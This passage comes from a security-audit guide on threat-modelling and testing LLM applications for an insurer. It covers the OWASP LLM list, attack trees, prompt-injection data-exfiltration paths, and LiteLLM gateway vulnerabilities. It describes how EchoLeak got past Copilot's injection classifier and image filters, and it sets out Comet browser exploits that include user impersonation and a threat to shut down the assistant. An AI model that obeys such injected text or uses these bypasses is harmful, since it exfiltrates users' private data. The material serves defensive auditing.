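Improper output handling, the category in last place, deserves the insurer's attention. It fell five places, but Invicti notes that OWASP widened it to include pages that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output, as the insurer's chat page does. If the insurer's testers worked down the list and ran out of time at number nine, they would miss the fault that lets an outsider collect the data.

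### Do good defences explain the low count for prompt injection?

Prompt injection would have ranked twelfth on incidents alone, according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026). The OWASP report attributes this to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the report as saying that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer clean exploits reach a public database.

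A low incident count cannot establish whether this explanation is right, because the count would also be low if attackers preferred easier methods, if victims didn't notice the attacks, or if the databases recorded this kind of attack poorly. Separating these possibilities would require comparing well-defended and poorly defended applications that face similar attacks.

There are good reasons to doubt that defences account for most of the gap. Companies also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high in both the vote and the incidents. Kroll's testers still often find prompt injection in clients' applications. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's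 Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June. The OWASP explanation is more convincing if "defences" means controls around the model, which might limit the harm from a successful injection so well that nobody reports it.

RockCyber offers a simpler explanation for the low count of prompt injection flaws. An entry in CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, describes a fault in a particular version of a product, but prompt injection often has no version number, no patch, and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken. A successful attack may also leave no error for monitoring software to detect, because the model gives a fluent and confident answer. Classification could lower the count further, since a classifier might reasonably label an incident as disclosure if an email makes an assistant leak a file.

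The vote also has weaknesses. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with contributing to the edition, but RockCyber says the expert ranking came from a survey of roughly 29 practitioners. It reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.20 for agreement between the experts and the incidents, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with anything from no real agreement to moderate agreement.

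The final ranking also cannot be a simple weighted average of the two sets of ranks. Prompt injection would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, and sensitive information disclosure, on which the two sources agree, would probably have ranked above it. The project must have weighted some other score or used its judgement.

The insurer can rank its threats without settling any of this. Its assistant reads email from strangers, so prompt injection belongs near the top of the list. Excessive agency, third on OWASP's list, hardly applies until the assistant can do more than answer questions.

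### Three methods tried on one company's system

Researchers have also built threat-modelling methods specifically for AI. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested three of them, all published in 2024, on a real system at a small German company. They chose the three after searching the literature in June 2025 and narrowing 337 candidate papers to eight. The AI-as-a-Service framework (AIaaS) applies STRIDE to groups of assets such as data and models. ADMIn lists attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI comes with software that draws on public catalogues, including ATLAS, to suggest threats.

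The company's system resembles the insurer's. It reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and uses rented models to produce market reports. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The usual STRIDE mapping gives 166 combinations of element and threat, which helps explain why practitioners find the method slow. The researchers limited their analysis to four AI-assisted processes and the flows in and out of them, then compared the threats each method identified to the 2025 edition of the OWASP list.

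| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
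| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The best two methods, ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn, covered the same four of the nine applicable categories. The study rates ThreatFinderAI's support as the broadest, but it differed from ADMIn mainly in flagging disclosure at the processes as well as the outgoing flows. All three methods concentrate on what goes into the model and how attackers interact with it, and miss what happens to the output afterwards. An auditor who relied on any of them could have overlooked the insurer's image-loading fault.

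Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores on all seven measures, including the effort it would require. They scored every method lowest on threats that arise from how people use the system, such as trusting its output too readily. One participant called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", and another wanted templates and a connection to the team's ticketing system. Both requests seem sensible, since teams are unlikely to fix threats that aren't in their ticketing system.

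The ratings are weak evidence about how the methods work in practice, because the seven developers read a report on the results and did not apply the methods themselves. The study also covers only one system, and the researchers had to judge which OWASP category each threat belonged to. They left out doubtful matches, which may understate the coverage. More importantly, a method gets credit for naming a category whether or not the system has that weakness. The study does not show whether any of the three methods would help testers find more real faults than an experienced analyst using plain STRIDE would.

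### Joining threats into attack trees

Nagaraja and Bahsi use attack–defence trees to show how an attacker would combine threats, which a list of threats does not show. They put the attacker's goal and its impact at the root, and the ways of reaching the goal on the branches. Each path has preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which exploits it.

Three connectors join the steps: OR requires any one branch, AND requires all of them in any order, and sequential AND (SAND) requires all of them in a fixed order. In the simplest example, an attacker who wants health records must first compromise the channel that carries prompts, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then inject a prompt.

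Here is a small tree for the insurer. The goal is to obtain details of a customer's claim, and either path achieves it:

- **Through the assistant:** (send a hostile email OR edit a wiki page) SAND the platform retrieves the text SAND the model writes claim details into an image address SAND the browser loads the image.
- **Through the log:** obtain the shared administrator password SAND open the prompt log.

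The tree makes it easier to see where a defence would help. Filtering emails would block one way into the first path but leave the wiki open. Stopping the chat page from loading images from outside servers would block both, even if the model followed every hostile instruction. It would not protect the log, which needs individual accounts and tighter access. Nagaraja and Bahsi similarly found that many threats to their healthcare assistant ran through a few dominant paths with shared choke points.

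The neat structure of their trees can hide missing threats, because every node comes from a list they compiled earlier. If the insurer's analysts leave image loading off their list, the first path appears to end harmlessly in the chat window. Analysts should therefore follow each answer to every place it goes before drawing the tree.

### From ranked threats to tests

Before testing, the analysts can rank the threats by how much harm each would do and how easily an attacker could attempt it. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) suggests starting by mapping every place where untrusted content can reach the model, then working out the worst outcome if that content contained hostile instructions. At the insurer, the hostile email comes first because the attacker needs no account and could expose medical details. The shared password comes next, since dozens of employees may have it. A forged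 doctor's letter ranks lower because the insurer would face that risk even without an assistant.

Each high-ranked threat then becomes a test whose result two people would judge the same way. Unique markers in the invented claims make this possible.

| Threat | Test | The control fails if |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider obtains claim details | Send a hostile email, then ask an ordinary question as a handler | The testers' server receives a marker from a claim |
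| A handler reads a restricted claim | Ask about an injury file from the household handler's account | The answer contains the file's marker |
| The cache ignores permissions | Ask as the injury handler, then reword the question as the household handler | The second answer contains the marker |
| Employees read the prompt log | Try to open it from each test account, and list everyone who has the administrator password | Anyone without an approved need can read it |
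| A false wiki page changes decisions | Plant a page that contradicts the official policy | The assistant presents the false rule as valid |
| A provider keeps data too long | Compare contracts and account settings with the insurer's retention rules | Either provider may keep text for longer than the rules allow |

The last test relies entirely on documents, and the report should make that clear. The analysts should also record which threats they chose not to test, and why.

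The diagram may need to change during testing. If the testers' server receives a request from a link-preview service missing from the diagram, the testers should add the service and find out what else the insurer sends to it.

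## Tracing prompt injection from untrusted text to harm

Suppose the insurer's testers send a hostile email to the claims address, ask the assistant an ordinary question as a claims handler, and see nothing arrive at their server. The search may have fetched other passages, the model may not have followed the instruction, or the browser may have blocked the image. A browser block is a control that will also stop the next email, but if the model did not follow the instruction, a different wording might still work.

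Auditors therefore treat an injection as a path with several steps, not just a bad prompt. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with plausible stories. Outside researchers showed the company an email that looked like routine follow-up on a staff reorganisation, and it worked in half of the tests. To catch such an email, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the context needed to check it.

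### Four elements of a harmful path

OpenAI applies source-sink analysis, an established method in software security, to prompt injection. The source is where untrusted text enters, and the sink is where model output causes an effect, such as a tool call or a page display. For an attacker to steal data, the model must also read the text and have access to something worth stealing. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a similar list: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attack fails if the insurer removes any one element.

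| Element | At the insurer | A way to remove it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of untrusted text | Anyone can email the claims address | Accept email only from trusted senders | The insurer cannot vouch for every customer |
| A model that reads the text | The platform puts email passages in the prompt | Search only the wiki | Handlers must read the correspondence themselves |
| Access to something valuable | The same prompt contains other customers' details | Limit each question to one claim | Handlers cannot compare claims |
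| A sink | The chat page loads images from any address | Load images only from the insurer's own server | Some diagrams disappear |

The last change, closing the outward channel, is the least burdensome. Vendors seem to agree. Willison lists more than a dozen products with this kind of flaw since 2023 and reports that vendors usually fixed it by closing that channel.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an AI agent have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive data or systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. The attack fails if the assistant processes only mail from trusted senders or has no access to real data. It also fails if the assistant can send mail only to trusted recipients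 or after a person has approved the draft. An agent that needs all three properties should not work without supervision.

Meta acknowledges that people may approve a warning without reading it, and that the rule does not cover lesser harms such as misinformation in an answer. Misinformation could still cost the insurer money if a customer's email made the assistant misstate a policy's terms and the handler then paid a claim that the policy excludes. The sink in that path is the handler's decision, so blocking outside images would not help, and the testers have to trace the path separately.

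### A customer's email at the insurer

The path to a data leak has five steps, and each leaves evidence that the testers can check.

1. A customer's email reaches the claims address, and the import adds it to the document store. Text extraction may discard the styling that hid a sentence from human readers, which leaves that sentence as ordinary text. The testers look for their marked email in the store.
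2. The platform indexes the email's passages. The testers check that the index contains the marked one.
3. A handler asks a question that matches the hostile passage, and the platform puts it in a prompt with passages from other documents. The gateway's log shows whether it did.
4. The model follows the passage and writes an image address that contains claim details from the rest of the prompt. The testers look for the address in the unformatted answer.
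5. The chat page displays the answer, and the browser requests the image. The server named in the address records the request, including the claim details. The handler may see only a broken image.

When an attack fails, these records show where it stopped. The testers can also check the last step without a successful injection, by giving the chat page a scripted answer that contains an image address on their own server. If the browser requests the image, the sink is open, and only the model's behaviour prevents a hostile email from causing a leak. The testers should include this in the audit report even if every email failed during the ten days of testing. Measuring how often an attack succeeds is a separate task that requires repeated trials.

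The contents of the prompt in step 3 limit what an attacker can steal with one answer. If the platform searches only the claim the handler has open, a hostile customer would mostly receive details from their own file. If it searches everything the handler is allowed to read, the prompt could include a stranger's medical report.

### EchoLeak, the same path in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated almost exactly this path in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. They found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). According to the paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the team discovered the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory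 in June.

Copilot already had defences against this kind of attack. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explains how his team got past each of them.

| Defence | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier looked for injected instructions | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
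| A filter removed outside links and images from answers | The attack used a less common notation that the filter did not cover |
| A browser policy allowed images only from approved addresses | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch any address passed to it |
| Copilot normally cited the documents it used | The email asked its reader not to refer to it |

The link filter and the browser policy were ordinary software, so a tester could have found the gaps in both without manipulating a model. If the insurer restricts images to its own server, the testers need to check that nothing on that server fetches outside addresses on request, as the Teams service did.

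The attackers also had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Ravia describes sending one long email that a retrieval system would split into many passages. Each passage had a heading on a different staff topic, such as onboarding or leave, followed by the same instructions, so Copilot could retrieve the email for questions on any of those topics. The team had also considered a subtler method, replacing characters in the text, which can move its vector far from the original while a model can still read it. In a test with an OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, compared with 1 for identical texts. But the team did not know which embedding model Copilot used, and the headings worked well enough.

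EchoLeak is "zero-click" in the sense that the victim does not have to click on anything in the email or the answer, but an employee still has to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from a production system, although Willison's list of similar flaws goes back to April 2023. Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that in earlier attacks, users had to point the chatbot at hostile content or the attacker could take only limited data.

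*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, so EchoLeak is evidence that such a path can exist in a mature product, not that criminals were using it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft called the problem "AI command injection" in its advisory, which is quoted in SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. That name describes only the start of the path, so a developer who read nothing else might never check the image policy.

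Other attacks have used different sources and sinks. In Shadowleak, described in the same 2026 analysis, a hostile email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send inbox data to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers could have missed it. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes another path through Microsoft 365 Copilot, a year after EchoLeak. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which carried the attacker's text into the prompt, and two conventional web flaws helped get the data out.

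### The audit of Perplexity's Comet browser

The assistant in EchoLeak could only write answers, but the one in Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, can also operate the browser much as a person would. It sits in a sidebar and can read the open page and the browsing history. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to audit these features before launch. Trail of Bits ran its tests in April 2025 and published *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* in February 2026.

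The auditors started with a threat model that divided Comet into two trust zones. The user's machine held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers held the chat and agent sessions. The assistant connected the zones through tools that could fetch web addresses, control the browser and search its history. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's data, but the assistant could open any site where the user was signed in. A hostile page that influenced the assistant could therefore reach the user's email.

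Trail of Bits developed four injection techniques. The attacker's page could present its instructions as directions for summarising the page, as a security check, as system instructions, or as a request from the user. The auditors combined these techniques into five exploits, each designed to send the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server when the user asked for a summary of the page.

| Exploit | Techniques | What the assistant did |
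|---|---|---|
| Fake CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from bots) | Security check | Opened a supposed abuse-detection page that redirected to Gmail, then copied and submitted the text |
| Fragments | Summarising directions | Assembled a page from three pieces, one of which redirected to Gmail, and sent the result in a web address |
| Fragments with a threat | Summarising directions, system instructions | Did the same after reading that it might be shut down for poor performance |
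| Security validator | Security check, system instructions | Submitted text for a safety check, including a notice that redirected to Gmail; the false validator replied that all was safe |
| User impersonation | User request, summarising directions | Read a false grant of permission on one page, then followed a second page's directions to collect and send the emails |

The source in each exploit was the attacker's page, which the model read because the user asked for a summary. The asset was the signed-in Gmail account. The browsing tool supplied both the access to that account and the sink, because the assistant could open Gmail and then send the messages out by opening an attacker's URL that contained them. Removing the tool would break the path, but Comet would lose much of its purpose, whereas the insurer can give up outside images much more easily.

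Four of the five exploits relied on redirects, an ordinary web feature that sends a browser from one address to another. The assistant requested a page on the attacker's site and was redirected to Gmail. A control that checked only the requested address would have missed this, so testers should include redirects when testing such controls.

### The exploit that needed its spelling mistakes

The threatening version of the fragments exploit contained three accidental misspellings. When the auditors corrected them, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it. Trail of Bits concludes that the exploit works only with the misspellings. The firm does not say how many times it tried each version, and a model can respond differently to the same text, so chance may account for part of the difference.

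Testers should save the exact text of every successful attack, including its mistakes. If an editor tidies the text for the report, the exploit may no longer work, and the client's engineers might conclude that they had fixed the flaw. It is better to retest with several variants and check the sink directly, because a small change in the model or the system prompt could defeat the original text and leave the path open.

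Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said that an audit of its Comet browser helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". But in August 2025, the security team at Brave, a rival browser, found that Comet still passed page text to its model without separating it from the user's request (Willison, *Agentic Browser Security*, 2025). Perplexity tried to fix the problem, but according to Willison, Brave later confirmed that the fixes had been defeated. Both accounts could be true if Perplexity blocked the five exploits it had seen but left others possible. Detectors do not eliminate the problem either. The Decoder reports that Perplexity found three harmless texts resembling prompts could cut detection accuracy from 90% to 81%.

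### Following data through a model call

Testers who attack a running system find only the paths they think to try. Auditors can also examine the source code with taint analysis, in which a program marks data from an untrusted source as tainted, follows it through the code, and reports any dangerous sink it reaches. To follow the data, the program needs to know which inputs of each function can affect the output, but no code provides that information for a call to a language model.

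*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that CodeQL and Semgrep, two established analysis tools, stop tracking the untrusted text at this point because they never mark the model's answer as tainted. ("NL/PL" stands for natural language and programming language.) A tool that instead treated every answer as tainted by every input would produce many false alarms.

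The PRISM method compares each input with the model's answer. The inputs are the values that a program inserts into a prompt template, such as a question or a retrieved passage. Three language models label what happened to each input, choosing from a list of 25 labels. An answer might copy an input, paraphrase it, summarise it, or reduce it to a yes or no. Four of the labels mean that the content did not reach the answer because the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the necessary capability, or refused.

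If L(p) is the set of labels on input p, and N is the set of those four labels, the rule is:

p reaches the answer if and only if L(p) ⊄ N

An input counts as blocked only if all its labels are among the four. The answer is tainted if at least one tainted input reaches it. PRISM then uses another language model to determine from the code whether the answer reaches a particular sink.

Xu and colleagues tested PRISM on 353 pairs of an input and a dangerous sink, taken from 62 Python files. Human reviewers judged that an attacker could reach the sink from the input in 110 of the pairs. The table gives the best result for each method, with counts calculated from the published percentages. F1 combines the share of real paths that a method finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

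| Method | Real paths found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every answer as tainted | 110 | 243 | 47.5% |
| Ask one model to judge the whole path | 75 | 54 | 62.8% |
| PRISM | 103 | 39 | 81.7% |

An auditor could usefully check 142 reports to find 103 real paths. But the 25 labels may deserve less credit than the table suggests, because they can only remove paths from the list. With GPT-5.5, PRISM raised the number of real paths found from 43 to 103, and that gain must come from asking the model a narrower question about the code alone. The comparison does not include a run that asks this question without the labels. The error analysis also counts 17 missed paths and 17 false alarms, which match none of the published PRISM results.

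PRISM was also correct on six known flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, both before and after they were fixed. This is encouraging, but six flaws are too few to establish an error rate.

### Sightline's measurements inside the model

Two of PRISM's researchers later developed a faster method, *Sightline*, with new colleagues (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026). It uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens as it produces the next one. Sightline runs a recorded prompt and answer through a model once and measures how strongly the answer's tokens attend to each input. A statistical classifier trained on labelled examples then predicts whether the model used the input or merely read it.

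The researchers proved that a small change to an input can affect a standard transformer's answer only through attention. But a model can also attend heavily to text that has no effect on its answer. They therefore used separate examples to set the classifier's threshold so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of real flows.

Sightline was tested on four open models and on code from 2,103 groups of related repositories that were not in its training data. It scored between 81.1% and 86.7% on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for inputs that reach the answer and inputs that do not. With the threshold set for a 1% miss rate, it missed about 1% of real flows and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the false ones.

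Sightline would clear only roughly 5% to 9% of all inputs, less than those percentages suggest, because only 12% to 14% of inputs failed to reach the answer in the first place. It takes 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call, while each language-model labeller takes about 13 seconds to judge one input. It can also use an open model to analyse another model's recorded calls. Scores then ranged from 4.2 points lower to 3.2 points higher than when the other model analysed its own calls. This could help an auditor whose client rents a closed model, although the tests used only small open models treated as closed.

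Xu and colleagues also replayed attacks on an AI agent whose security policy blocked consequential tool calls labeled "untrusted". Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and the policy blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

### What code analysis misses

Both methods judge what a model did with particular text. PRISM used a language model to fill the prompts with plausible values, which were mostly harmless. A model might ignore an ordinary email and obey a hostile one in the same place. Human reviewers found that an attacker could still reach the sink in four of 30 pairs whose PRISM labels included "ignored". Sightline similarly proves that a model can pay almost no attention to an input even when changing that input would change its answer. Its 1% miss rate assumes that new calls resemble the calibration examples, but an attacker has every reason to write something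 different. Clearance by either method is therefore weak evidence that an input is safe.

An input can also influence an answer without giving an attacker control of it. For example, an accurate summary of a customer's email depends on the email but does the insurer no harm. Testers still have to find out whether hostile text can make the model write an outside address.

Other gaps concern the code around the model. Most of the real paths that PRISM missed ran through software frameworks, callbacks or several processing steps, and the paper leaves chains of model calls for future work. The insurer's path is also harder to trace because one program stores the email and another retrieves it months later. An analysis of the second program would start at the document store, so the auditor has to configure the tool to treat text from the store as untrusted.

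The sink may also lie outside the analysed code. The confirmed flaws in PRISM's main test involved running code or system commands, querying databases, having a server fetch addresses, and loading unsafe data. At the insurer, the handler's browser makes the dangerous request, and the only relevant line in the server's code may be the one that returns the answer. Whether the browser loads the image depends on the chat page and its security settings.

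Code analysis would be more useful to the insurer for finding model calls missing from the data-flow diagram, such as an overnight job that summarises new emails for managers. The testers could then trace each summary to the page or message where a manager reads it and check whether that page or message also loads outside images. Sightline could help after an incident too, because the insurer's gateway logs whole prompts and answers. If an answer contained a suspicious address, an investigator could use Sightline to narrow down which retrieved email had influenced it.

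## Examining an LLM gateway

Every prompt and answer passes through the gateway server in readable form, and the server holds the keys to both model providers. Someone who controls it therefore doesn't have to rely on the assistant retrieving a malicious email and the model obeying it, as an outsider who emails the insurer would. The testers should attack the gateway directly as well as send prompts through it.

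Suppose the insurer runs LiteLLM, the open-source gateway described earlier. In 2026 attackers twice published malicious versions of it, and researchers reported about a dozen serious flaws. It is downloaded 97 million times a month, according to *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026). Popular software attracts more scrutiny, so a rival gateway with fewer published flaws is not necessarily safer.

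### A checklist by function

| Function | What the auditor does | Failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Login and host handling | Sends missing, invalid and default keys, and malformed host names | The gateway answers anything but a refusal |
| Team keys and roles | Calls every function from the lowest role; tries to edit protected fields of its own account | A user widens a key or changes their own role |
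| Provider keys | Finds where each key is stored and who can read it; revokes a test key | The old key still works |
| Admin interface | Lists the administrators; tries to reach the interface from an ordinary office computer | Shared accounts, or a login page open to everyone |
| Routing and callbacks | Compares running code and settings with the approved copy; tries to change a provider's address | Unapproved code handles traffic, or prompts go to an unknown server |
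| Tool-server connections | Calls each tool with an invalid login | The tool runs |
| Content filters | Sends marked personal data, then stops the filter service and sends it again | The data reaches the provider |
| Logging | Sends a fake credential and searches every log for it | The credential appears in readable text |
| Separation of tenants | Uses one team's key to request another team's models, tools and records | The request succeeds |
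| Spending limits | Sets a tiny budget and exceeds it with many requests at once | Spending continues well past the limit |
| Dependencies | Compares installed versions with advisories; repeats the installation | A known flaw, or an installer that fetches whatever is newest |

The staging copy should have the same web server in front of the gateway as production and run the same number of gateway instances, because some of the faults below depend on those two details.

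### LiteLLM in 2026

Most of the chronology comes from LiteLLM's notices. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* and Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) add the dates when researchers reported some of the flaws and when attackers began exploiting one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 February | Obsidian Security privately reports a route from ordinary user to administrator; version 1.83.14 completes the fix on 25 April |
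| 24 March | Attackers publish malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 |
| 30 March | LiteLLM releases 1.83.0 from a rebuilt release process |
| 3 April | LiteLLM describes three flaws fixed in 1.83.0, one of them found by its auditor, Veria Labs |
| April | Version 1.83.7 fixes an SQL injection (CVE-2026-42208) and a command injection (CVE-2026-30623); 1.84.0 fixes two login bypasses |
| 8 June | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists another command injection, CVE-2026-42271 |
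| 7 July | Attackers use one of the login bypasses (CVE-2026-59822) against decoy servers |
| 9 September | The security company Wiz publishes its research on LiteLLM |
| 21 October | Attackers publish malicious version 1.107.0 |

A customer who upgraded to 1.83.0 because an auditor had just examined the gateway would still have been vulnerable to the SQL injection, the first command injection, both login bypasses and Obsidian's entire route. Auditors should compare the installed version with every later advisory.

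Searching by CVE number is less reliable. LiteLLM's notice about one of the login bypasses links to CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM uses. LiteLLM's own flaw is CVE-2026-49468. News dates can also mislead. In October, Woollacott reported on CVE-2026-35029, which LiteLLM had fixed in version 1.83.0 more than six months earlier.

### Login and host handling

A gateway has to process a caller's key before it knows who the caller is, so strangers can exploit any flaw in that code. LiteLLM had a SQL injection flaw there, from version 1.81.16 until the fix in 1.83.7, that attackers could exploit without an account. An auditor with the source code could have caught it by following the key from the incoming request to the database query. Tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep are well suited to checking this path because it contains no model call.

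Veria Labs found a different login fault during the audit that LiteLLM commissioned after March. Dholakia and Jaffer report in *Security Update* that the gateway stored recent logins under the first 20 characters of each user's token. Tokens signed with the same method start with the same characters, so an attacker could forge one that matched another user's entry and take over that session. The fault affected only an optional login method that is off by default. A tester would probably have found it by signing in as one user, then as another, and checking which name the gateway returned.

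The host-handling bypass was possible because two parts of the software read a request's path from different places. A web request contains a host name and a path to a particular function, which Starlette combines into a full address. LiteLLM's access check read the path from this rebuilt address, while the framework chose the function using the original path. With a malformed host name, the check could approve one function while the framework ran another. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) explains that most deployments were protected because a web server or load balancer in front of the gateway rejected or corrected such names.

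The security firm X41 D-Sec found the same kind of bypass in a source-code audit of vLLM, which companies use to run open-weight models on their own machines. GitHub's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026) rates it critical. In versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0, an attacker could use the model without the required key unless a standards-compliant server such as nginx stood in front of vLLM. X41 traced the cause to the web framework and the servers beneath it, which did not filter invalid characters out of host names. Auditors who find a fault in a shared component should check the client's other programs for it. The insurer's retrieval platform, for example, might well use the same framework.

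Testers could have caught both bypasses by sending malformed host names directly to the program's network port. A test from outside the network would have missed them because its requests would have gone through the front server. An intruder already inside the network could have connected to the program directly.

The simplest login failure is an unchanged default key. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes Wiz's scan of about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Expert Insights reports that 294 of the 3,074 gateways accepted the default master key printed in LiteLLM's documentation, and 191 of those required no login at all. The other 103 required a login, but anyone could pass it with the key from the quickstart guide. Wiz scanned only gateways open to the internet, so the 9.6% rate may not hold for internal ones like the insurer's, but trying the default key on those takes only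 a minute.

### Roles, keys and the admin interface

LiteLLM's ordinary users can call models and create keys for themselves. Organisation administrators manage one department or client, and proxy administrators control the whole gateway. The software authorises each request in two stages. It first checks whether the caller may reach a function, and the function should then check what the caller may do with it.

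Obsidian Security found that neither stage was reliable. A key can carry a list of permitted functions, which is meant to restrict what the key can do. But the first check also granted access to any function on the list, and the gateway stored whatever list the user supplied, so an ordinary user could create a key with more access than they had themselves (CVE-2026-47101). The function for editing one's own account then let users change any field, including their role (CVE-2026-47102). Combined with a flaw in the content filters, these faults let someone with a default account take control of the server. Obsidian rates the severity of the combination 9.9 out of 10.

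Organisation administrators didn't need to exploit the first fault, because they could already reach the account-editing function. In a company where each department has its own organisation, the administrator of one department could have become administrator of every department.

The auditor lists every function, calls each one from every role, and compares the results with the documented behavior. The auditor then tries to change fields that a user should not control. This work is tedious, but it would have exposed CVE-2026-35029, in which the function for changing the gateway's settings never checked the caller's role.

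Auditors who find one missing check should search the code for others like it. Every function that wrote keys failed to check the permission list, and LiteLLM needed three changes to fix the flaw. LiteLLM merged a first patch for the content filters within five days of Obsidian's report, but the full repair took 65 days.

Dholakia and Jaffer acknowledge that LiteLLM also stored passwords as unsalted hashes, a scrambled form that attackers can often reverse by guessing, and sometimes as plain text. Several functions returned the hash to any signed-in user, and the login page accepted the hash in place of the password. Testers would notice the storage problem in the database's user table, and the others in the gateway's replies to an ordinary account.

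### Provider keys, routing and callbacks

Obsidian Security found provider keys stored in plain text in configuration files and encrypted in the database, with the decryption key on the same server. The encryption therefore protects the keys if someone steals a database backup, but not if an intruder controls the server. The auditor should ask how quickly the insurer could replace every provider key, then have the insurer replace one in staging and confirm that the old key no longer works.

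Attackers can also steal keys in transit. Woollacott reports that Check Point researchers found a way to redirect the gateway's requests to an attacker's server, which would receive the provider key with each request (CVE-2026-59823). Testers can look for such faults by trying to change a provider's address from each account, both in the settings and in a single request. A firewall that lets the gateway contact only approved providers would limit the damage from undiscovered faults.

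The same firewall would help reduce the risk from a LiteLLM feature that Wiz examined. Administrators can create routes that forward requests to any address, including addresses inside the company's cloud network that issue temporary credentials. According to Expert Insights, Wiz considers this intended behavior when administrators are trusted, but a path to credential theft when they can't be.

Callbacks are code that the gateway runs on every request and response, usually to record them, though a callback can also alter them. Callbacks loaded from the configuration file do not appear in LiteLLM's admin interface, so an auditor who checks only that interface will miss a malicious one. The reliable check is to compare the deployed code and configuration, file by file, with the copies the insurer approved.

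### Tool servers and content filters

LiteLLM can also connect models to tools, such as a search engine or a ticketing system, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. The login bypass that attackers used in July was in this part of the gateway. Fallback code could not tell valid tokens from invalid ones, so any token opened a session with the tool servers. An attacker could then reach any tool that the organisation had configured for open access. Shriki reports that Wiz confirmed the fault on hundreds of public gateways. Calling each tool with an invalid token would have revealed the fault.

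Wiz first saw attackers exploit this flaw on its decoys ten weeks after the patch but one day before the CVE entry appeared. CISA did not list the flaw until 2 September, so an insurer that waited for either notice would have acted after attacks had begun. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* adds that the decoys also attracted cryptocurrency mining and attempts to steal credentials from running AI systems.

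Some tool servers are programs that the gateway starts on its own machine. OX Security pointed out in April that the standard MCP software runs whatever command it receives, which made LiteLLM's functions for adding and previewing tool servers a command injection risk. LiteLLM emphasised that an attacker needed a valid key, but attackers could bypass the login by chaining CVE-2026-42271, the command injection flaw that CISA listed in June, with the Starlette flaw. An auditor can look for such faults by listing every place in the code that starts a program and tracing who can influence the command. The report should rate the whole chain, because each flaw looks tolerable on its own.

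LiteLLM responded to the April report by restricting these functions to proxy administrators. Obsidian Security showed that an administrator of version 1.88.0 could still run commands on the server through them, but described this as a trade-off rather than a bug. The insurer's shared administrator password is therefore a more serious problem than assumed in the threat model, because anyone who has it can take over the server as well as read the prompt log.

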